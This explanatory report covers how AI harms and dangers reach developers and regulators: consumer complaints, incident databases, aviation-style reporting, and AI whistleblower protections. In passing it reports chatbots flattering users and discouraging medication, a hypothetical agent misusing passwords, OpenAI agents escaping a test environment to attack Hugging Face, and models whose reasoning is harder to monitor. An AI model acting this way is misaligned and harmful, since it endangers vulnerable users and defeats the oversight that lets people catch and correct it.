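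People who depend on a chatbot may complain only when they lose it. One person told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, that they shook uncontrollably after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. In the complaint, which appears in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, they also said that their psychiatrist had seen improvement with the model's help. The distress may have been real, but a company that only counted such complaints would conclude that it should bring the model back, and would learn little about whether the dependence had been healthy.

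Language also affects whose feedback reaches developers, because users who can't read the chatbot's answer or the complaint form are unlikely to report the problem. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English, and that the scoring model was biased toward English answers. After the team collected more preferences from Hindi conversations, failures on a difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%.

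Relatives can sometimes report for someone who can't. In March 2025, a mother in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. She had not told OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number for the company.

### Public records of harm

Her complaint was one of 93 about ChatGPT that the FTC received in about a year, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. Many of the complaints were about ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that were hard to cancel. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints that blamed chatbots for causing or worsening delusions or paranoia.

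The number of people in trouble could be far higher. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from conversations that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. ChatGPT may not have caused any of these cases, but the comparison suggests that complaints to a consumer agency are a poor measure of the size of the problem.

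Even a few complaints can be informative. In one, a user in Washington State described asking ChatGPT for reassurance on 11 April 2025 and being told repeatedly that they were not hallucinating. Both this complaint and the Utah mother's describe events before OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT more flattering. Nobody has verified the complaints, but if they are accurate, withdrawing the update could not have solved the problem.

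The FTC uses complaints to decide what to investigate and shares them with other law enforcement agencies, but it doesn't answer each one. In September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Complaints may have contributed to the investigation, but the agency hasn't said so.

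Other records rely mostly on journalists. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors combine reports of the same event into one entry. Some entries begin with outside tests of a product or with a lawsuit, like one about a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon whose parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that gathers news stories automatically and lists about 17,930 incidents and hazards.

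These collections are better for identifying types of harm than for measuring how common each type is. The AI Incident Database's 2026 roundup found a steady stream of deepfake scams, in which criminals imitate trusted people, and a growing number of incidents involving AI agents. It noted that scammers often imitate someone familiar in a particular country, so English-language news alone would miss many cases. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Time that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, added that trends are hard to see because the database mixes chatbots with self-driving cars and other technologies. A rise in entries may also just reflect more journalists covering AI.

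There is little evidence that companies change their products because of a database entry. They seem to respond more to lawsuits and officials. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and a week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. In December, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) announced a letter demanding better safeguards from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. Storyboard18 reports that the letter asked companies to publish how quickly they detect and respond to sycophantic and delusional answers. That would let outsiders check whether warnings lead to fixes.

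Georgetown Law (2025) also lists a proposal to make companies tell users directly if they had received harmful sycophantic answers, and give examples. This could help people who never noticed the harm. After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI could have written to people whom the model had encouraged to stop taking medication. The company would have to search private conversations to find them, and a clumsy message could frighten someone already in distress, so this would suit serious cases better than ordinary flattery.

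### What aviation does differently

Airlines learned to share warnings after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake at the same place and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

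The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish anyone. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed not to use the reports against the people who file them, and usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

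No organization does for AI what NASA does for aviation. The FTC can take a company to court, so a company's lawyers will be careful about what they tell it. The AI Incident Database can't punish anyone, but it also has no access to a company's logs and can't protect a company that admits a mistake from being sued. The EU and California require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones, according to Time. That excludes most near misses, which were much of what aviation learned from.

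Pilots can also notice mistakes more easily than chatbot users can. A pilot knows the assigned altitude and can see that the aircraft is 500 feet too low, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a heart drug often has nothing to compare the answer with. When a report reveals a dangerous defect in an aircraft, the FAA can order every airline that flies that type of aircraft to fix it. No American agency routinely orders such fixes for AI models.

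AI companies could adopt aviation's compromise, which protects reports of near misses but not of accidents. Keeping accident reports confidential too would be a mistake, because it could deny people injured by a chatbot the evidence they need to claim compensation. Protecting near-miss reports could let a developer warn its competitors before anyone was hurt if, for example, it found in testing that user ratings were making its model flatter people. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gave other developers much the same warning, but only after millions of people had seen the failure.

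## How can employees report dangers, and what protects them?

Employees may see a fault in test results that never leave the company, months before users have the product and can report it. But employees also have more to lose by speaking up. They may lose their jobs, and some people who left OpenAI stood to lose shares they had already earned.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork included a non-disparagement agreement, which barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, who saw a copy of the agreement while reporting for Vox.

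Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI by 18 April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, refused to give up the right to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the equity at stake at nearly $2 million. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, that was 85% of the family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with about $350,000. A separate confidentiality agreement still barred Kokotajlo from revealing OpenAI's secrets.

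After Vox published the story in May, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. He also denied having known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the terms. The clause could silence former employees even if OpenAI never enforced it, because people who signed and stayed silent out of fear gave OpenAI no reason to cancel their equity.

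Within days, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and said it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement to release them from it. A comment on *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the message, and that the agreement still barred anyone who hadn't from saying so. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal and say the law offered little protection.

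### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Four of them still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. The only current employee of either company who gave a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

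1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with money people have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
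4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. (Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or any other punishment for making a report.)

The fourth request is the most demanding for companies, because it would sometimes let an employee override a confidentiality agreement. The signatories accept that staff should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and, once a company has an adequate anonymous process, should start there. Until then, they want staff to be free to go public. A company can therefore reduce the risk of leaks by setting up an adequate process. But the letter doesn't define failure, so if a company investigates an employee's warning and rejects it, the two could disagree about whether the process failed.

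The signatories also explained that existing law was little help because ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In the fall of 2026, some of Google DeepMind's London staff found that their contracts barred them from ever criticizing Google, even after leaving. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned on 20 October over Google's military work and then publicly criticized the company despite the clause. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Liguori had always been prepared to be fired but said that "being sued by Google is different".

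A second researcher resigned that month for similar reasons. The two departures led British colleagues to check their contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause. One told the Washington Post that even if Google couldn't enforce the clause, it was meant "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

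Google answered that it does not enforce the clause against people who have left. It also changed the contracts of new hires so that the ban ends with their employment, and pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns. Staff with older contracts want the clause removed, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). They are right to ask, because a later executive could withdraw the promise, and somebody deciding whether to speak to a journalist shouldn't need a lawyer to work out how far it protects them. If Google doesn't intend to use the clause, it would lose very little by deleting it.

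British law already limits such clauses. The Employment Rights Act 1996 forbids employers from punishing workers for disclosures that they reasonably believe are in the public interest and show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a likely danger to someone's health or safety. It also cancels any contract term that would prevent such a disclosure. But Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that the law doesn't protect all public criticism. Liguori objected largely to military contracts that newspapers had already reported. A non-disparagement clause can stop former employees from criticizing the company even over widely known facts, and the Act may not protect them.

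### What a reporting channel needs

Most people who see a danger will want to tell their employer before they consider going to a newspaper or a regulator. Suppose Noor, an engineer at a large AI developer, builds the software that lets a model operate customers' computers. In about one test task in 400, the model finds a password and uses it without permission. At a hospital that gave it 200 tasks a day, this would happen every other day on average. Noor thinks the model could eventually shut down a hospital's systems and several patients could die. Her manager has read her analysis, considers the risk acceptable and plans to release the model in a month. The company has followed its own safety policy, and no law forbids the release.

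Noor first needs a channel that accepts her kind of concern. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) describes the institute's survey of AI developers, which asked whether their policies cover violations of law, violations of the company's public safety framework, and credible safety concerns that may violate neither. Noor's report fits only the third category.

She also needs anonymity, which takes more than leaving the name field off a form. If only four people have seen the password tests, her manager can guess who reported them. An independent organization could run the channel, remove identifying details and pass investigators' questions to her through a mailbox that doesn't reveal her identity. Investigators could also question everyone who works on the product, so that an interview with Noor doesn't stand out. The letter's phrase "verifiably anonymous"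 sets a higher standard, because staff must be able to check that the company can't trace them.

Noor's report must then bypass her manager, who made the decision she is challenging. Sending it to the company's lawyers creates another conflict of interest, because they may have to defend the company if she sues. The Future of Life Institute asked whether the people who handle reports can open an investigation themselves, even into senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. Outside experts would help, since a lawyer probably can't tell whether a model that misuses a password once in 400 tasks is a nuisance or an emergency. If the investigators and management still disagree, the board should decide.

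The deadline for responding to a report should depend on the danger. EU law gives a company seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three more months to say what it has done. That is reasonable for a suspicious invoice, but Noor's company will release the model in one month. In a case like hers, the investigators should be able to delay the release until they have an answer.

They should also tell Noor what they found. If the company stops the model from reading stored passwords without telling her, she may tell a newspaper about a danger that no longer exists. If the company rejects her concern, its reasons might persuade her. If they don't, she needs to know who outside the company can look at the case, such as a regulator or an independent body with the right expertise.

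Finally, the policy has to forbid retaliation, and somebody has to check that managers obey. One employee told the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channel. AIWI's *AI Companies* suggests publishing the share of reporters who have since left the company. The measure is good, but one year's figure will often mean little. If 10% of all staff leave each year, there is about a 7% chance that at least three of ten reporters will leave even without retaliation. A company should therefore combine several years of data and also compare reporters' pay and promotions with their colleagues'.

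### What developers have published

Outsiders can't tell whether most companies' channels have these features. AIWI rated how much six developers disclosed about their whistleblowing systems. All six said they had a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy. None published outcomes, such as how many reports it had received and resolved. The ratings measure only transparency, so a company with a poor policy could still score well.

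The AIWI campaign behind these ratings, announced in *Call on AI Companies*, asks every developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, and then evidence of how well the system works. AIWI argues that competitors would learn nothing valuable from these policies because they contain procedures and legal guarantees. One company, which AIWI hasn't named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

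The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (November 2025), part of its AI Safety Index, also found that OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy and Anthropic had not. Anthropic said it would share more soon. It had publicly described three main reporting channels and gave the institute further details on who was covered, how it kept reports confidential and how it protected people who reported outside the company. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic had also promised that staff could anonymously report violations of that policy and that no non-disparagement clause would stop them from raising safety concerns. The second promise meets much of the first request in the "Right to Warn" letter.

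OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after the scandal over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the policy as quite general and giving little detail on how the company would protect people who used it. Reports also went through OpenAI's legal team. Anthropic and then OpenAI have since updated their policies, and The Information described OpenAI's new version as going further than Anthropic's. AIWI's rating of Anthropic is therefore probably out of date, and Transformer's criticisms may no longer apply to OpenAI.

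AIWI listed the other four companies, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI, as having disclosed that they had policies but not published them, so there is less to compare. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' reporting systems in the Netherlands, which ranked Google among the bottom three. Slightly more than half of the companies in a Dutch study published statistics on whistleblowing cases, so it would not be unusual for AI developers to do the same.

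A published policy would also help employees. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors of leading developers, and found that many did not know or understand their company's system, and some were afraid to ask. One former employee said that managers were automatically told who had attended training on internal whistleblowing. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may be warier than their colleagues, so these interviews don't show how common the problem is. But any company could quickly check whether its managers are told who attends this training, and correct it if so.

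### Would the law protect Noor?

Most American whistleblower laws would not protect Noor. According to Sayidali and colleagues, private-sector protections generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts. She might have a claim under securities law if her company had misled investors about the model's safety, but the model's danger alone would not give her one.

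The table compares two state laws, the EU's rules and a bill before Congress.

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Court orders and attorney's fees |
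| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, back pay and, in the worst cases, punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act, including an act that defeats its purpose | The company, the authorities or, under certain conditions, the public | Full compensation and temporary protection during a case |
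| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees; a later version adds contractors | A violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A superior, federal authorities or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would not protect Noor, for two reasons. First, she builds a product, and the law's protections for AI whistleblowers cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. Second, the several deaths she fears are too few to count as a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries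 out without meaningful human oversight. Noor's scenario might meet that requirement.

Suppose her colleague Marek, who does work on the risk team, calculates that the model could shut down twenty hospitals at once and kill 60 people. If his belief is reasonable, SB 53 would protect him if he told the attorney general, but not if he told a newspaper. He could also use the anonymous internal channel that the law requires of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The company would then have to update him every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it would also have to tell its officers and directors, except any he had accused, about reports made through the channel.

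California's general whistleblower law covers Noor as well as Marek, but it mainly protects employees who report lawbreaking, and her company hasn't broken any laws.

**New York.** If Noor worked in New York, she would probably be protected. Section 740 of the state's labor law doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule, and a reasonable belief that a model could cut off hospital care is serious enough. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, and she has done so. The law drops this requirement in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence. Public bodies include regulators, prosecutors and legislatures, but not the press.

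In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), anyone with relevant inside knowledge can use it, but New York can't necessarily protect everyone who does. An engineer employed in California can send James a tip, but would probably have to rely on Californian or federal law if the company fired them. James may also be unable to act against a model that is dangerous but legal. From 1 January 2027, her office will also be able to enforce the state's RAISE Act, which will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

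Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. To be protected, Noor would have to report a breach, not just a danger. But the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so she could report that her company had failed to do so. She would be protected even if she was wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds for believing it. Her case would be much weaker if the company had studied the password problem carefully and judged it less serious than she did.

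The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through an encrypted channel. They don't have to tell their employer first. The directive is also the only law in the table that can protect someone who goes to the press. That protection applies, for example, if the authorities failed to take appropriate action in time, or if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Noor can't sign these rights away in an employment contract.

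Noor's options and protections depend on where she works. In San Francisco, she could use the AI Office's tool to report a model sold in Europe, but the directive's protections against dismissal work through EU countries' national laws and would probably not cover an American employment contract. In London, which is also outside the EU, she could rely on the UK's Employment Rights Act. It protects people who report dangers to health and safety even when nobody has broken a rule, but sets stricter conditions for telling the press than for telling an employer.

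Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. By late August, Congress had enacted neither. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

Under Grassley's bill, Noor could report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The bill would also bar companies from making employees agree in advance to settle disputes over such reports in private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues suggest that such a law might have helped in the case of the Hugging Face breach, because it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the breach and warned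 the government. They consider the bill the strongest proposal, although they see significant gaps in it.

If her company did fire her, Noor would still have to connect the dismissal to her report. OpenAI and its critics disagree about this kind of connection in the case of a safety executive the company dismissed in January 2026. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. The EU directive also makes the employer justify its decision. These rules can matter as much as the definition of danger, because managers rarely write down that they are firing someone for speaking up.

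### How wide should protection be?

It is fair to call California's SB 53 progress. The law expressly protects certain AI whistleblowers and requires some companies to set up anonymous channels, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. However, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

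The limit on who can report is the hardest part of the law to defend. People outside the risk team often find problems the team has missed, as Noor did while building a product. Contractors who label data or attack models for a developer may see dangerous answers before any employee does. The company writes the job descriptions, so it has some influence over who counts as responsible for risk. An engineer who has to consult a lawyer to find out whether they are covered may say nothing.

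A law that protects only warnings about the largest disasters encourages people to wait for better evidence, even though an earlier warning would give the company more time to fix the fault. When Noor first noticed the stolen passwords, for example, she could not have known whether they would lead to three deaths, 60 or none.

Developers have reasons for wanting narrow rules. The Information reports that several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might get out. For instance, a competitor might learn from Noor's test records how the company trains its agents. Some information is also dangerous to disclose, such as a prompt that gets past a model's biology safeguards.

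A broad rule could also turn every disagreement into a legal case. Safety researchers often argue about acceptable risk, and some think nobody should be building these models at all. If any expression of fear counted as a protected disclosure, a company might hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who had once written a worried memo. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, lists several pressures that companies already face: scrutiny of what they tell investors about AI, government incentives for staff to report quickly to outsiders, and state-law lawsuits over retaliation.

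These are better arguments for limiting where secret information may go than for limiting who may report a danger. A confidential report to an attorney general doesn't make anything public. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and start with an internal process if a good one exists. The law can also treat the report separately from how someone gathered the evidence. The EU directive, for example, doesn't excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, such as breaking into a computer system.

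Requiring a danger to be "substantial and specific" addresses much of the worry about vague complaints. Noor can name the model, the behavior, how often it happens and which customers it could hurt. A memo saying that AI might destroy humanity would have trouble meeting that standard. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the same test has applied to US federal employees for decades, and courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

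A narrow law can also leave employees liable for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Noor does not suspect a violation, so she could not safely rely on this immunity if she sent her test records to a regulator. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers. Companies could still sue people who gave the same records to a competitor.

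Broader protection would give regulators more reports to assess, including some that only specialists can understand. An attorney general's office that received Noor's records would need a computer secure enough to store them and someone who could tell whether the password tests were realistic. Without that person, the office would have to ask her company to explain the evidence, which could reveal that somebody had made a report.

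## Does employee reporting make companies safer?

Studies of corporate fraud suggest that employees uncover a good deal of it, and that rewarding them for reporting it probably also deters some fraud. There is much less evidence from AI, mainly a few disputes that reached the press. The employer and employee usually disagree about why the employee lost the job. It is often easier to establish whether the employer fixed the reported problem, which matters more for safety.

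### A warning before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times revealed the emails, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of its report.

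An anonymous hotline to management would not have solved this problem, since the warning had already reached people who could act on it. It might have helped if the employees could have bypassed the executives and warned the board or a regulator. Going to the chief executive might not have been enough. A Chinese summary of the Times report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that employees described Sam Altman as not deeply involved in security and said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions.

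There is some evidence that better monitoring could have limited the damage. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it has to catch, so the replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time. But even a few hours' notice might have been enough to shut the agents down.

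By the end of October, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It did so after the breach, so little of the credit belongs to the employees' warning. Nobody outside the company knows how many other warnings its executives received in the same months, or how many of those were mistaken.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, the arguments a company makes that its models are safe.

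OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it later called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not said publicly what any of them shared. Each of the three has described the reason OpenAI gave in posts quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and by Koch and two co-authors. They respond to OpenAI mostly in their open letter.

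| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Senior people supported the work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
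| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. This may help OpenAI's case, though people use disappearing messages out of ordinary caution as well as to hide misconduct. If the messages are gone, neither side can easily prove what was in them. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

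Koch and his co-authors think OpenAI was hypocritical to dismiss the three employees two days after signing the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. The charge is only partly fair, because a company can consistently give evaluators access under a contract and forbid its staff to share secrets with other outsiders. But METR is an evaluator, and if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished him for doing the work it had assigned to him. OpenAI could respond by letting an independent reviewer examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without the confidential details.

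Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI for some of those answers on 29 October, sending 11 sets of questions and requesting a reply by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply, and there is no sign that the researchers have sued.

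Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny leaking anything and say that they dealt with outsiders as part of their jobs, so it would be misleading to treat this as a simple case of whistleblowing. Their main safety concern was that models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also acknowledged in public. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes in its own documentation as harder to monitor. Korbak had been looking for the cause, so his dismissal may have delayed a fix.

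The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It did not, and METR is part of OpenAI's November program, though with less access than Altman had promised.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document sent to outside researchers for comment, and that OpenAI had been angry about a memo to the board criticizing the company's security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal.

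### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to offer erotica to adults. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections, which included concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to the American radio station KFGO.

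Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The timing makes retaliation plausible, but an employer can also have a valid complaint against someone who is right about a product.

OpenAI shelved "adult mode" in March, so the danger she had warned about did not reach users. Outsiders can't tell how much her objections contributed to the decision, because many others had raised concerns too.

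### A faulty tool at Veterans Affairs

The problem and its outcome are clearer in a case from the US government. In October 2020, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) took on a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a technologist on a temporary appointment, to help shorten veterans' wait for disability benefit decisions. The department had an AI tool that was supposed to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labor. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes what the fellow found.

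He tested the tool and told his supervisor in March 2021 that it made wrong predictions and that the claimed savings were not real. He then analyzed 716,000 claims and found that the tool was delaying them by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated ones. In April, he described the problems in a blog post that the department had approved. The department put the tool back into production in a new version with the same underlying classifier, so in May he went to the chief technology officer.

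By July the department had withdrawn the tool, conceding that it probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The department removed him on 7 July, when his performance rating was "Fully Successful".

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, dismissed his case without deciding whether the VA had retaliated. In September 2026, a federal appeals court reversed the dismissal because his allegations were detailed and well supported on their face. The court has not ruled that the VA retaliated, so after more than five years the fellow has won only the right to have his case heard.

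This is the best AI example of the value of employee reports. The fellow measured the harm, he told people with authority, and the department withdrew the tool. If his analysis was right, veterans whose claims would have gone through the tool now wait five days less on average. Nobody seems to have published waiting times from before and after the withdrawal to confirm this, and the department may also have relied on other evidence when it decided to withdraw the tool. The case also shows that an employer can accept a warning and still get rid of the person who gave it.

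### Why outsiders struggle to judge these cases

Whether a company wants to protect its secrets or silence a critic, it may investigate the employee's messages, cite a confidentiality rule and decline to give details. The violation may be real in either case, because many people break small rules at work and a hostile manager can choose whose violations to punish. The most useful evidence would be how the company treated others who broke the same rule but had not raised concerns, which outsiders rarely know.

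Raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job, so researchers who are dismissed will often have raised one recently, whatever the reason for their dismissal. Suppose that 80% of a company's safety staff raise a serious concern in any six months, and that the company dismisses three safety staff for reasons unrelated to safety. The chance that all three raised a concern in the previous six months is about 51% (0.8³). In a sales department where only 10% of staff do so, the chance would be 0.1%. The fact that dismissed safety researchers had raised concerns is therefore weak evidence of retaliation by itself. The timing of the dismissals, the written reasons for them and the treatment of colleagues can make the evidence much stronger.

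Successful reports are even harder to study because they usually leave no public trace. If an engineer persuades a manager to repair a monitoring system before a test, nothing goes wrong and no journalist hears about it. Outsiders mostly know about cases in which the report failed or somebody lost their job. Judging by these cases alone makes internal reporting look less useful than it is, and may also make it look riskier for employees.

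### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

Researchers have larger samples in other industries. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, exposed 7%. No single group dominated, which suggests that companies and regulators should not rely on just one group to expose wrongdoing.

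Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The American government pays for much of the country's health care, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, typically 15% to 30%. Other differences between health care and other industries may also explain some of the gap. For example, false bills may be easier for an ordinary employee to recognize than false accounts.

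The study covers only frauds that became public, so it misses those that nobody discovered and those that a company quietly stopped after an employee complained. It shows who uncovered fraud that had already happened, but not whether reporting prevented any.

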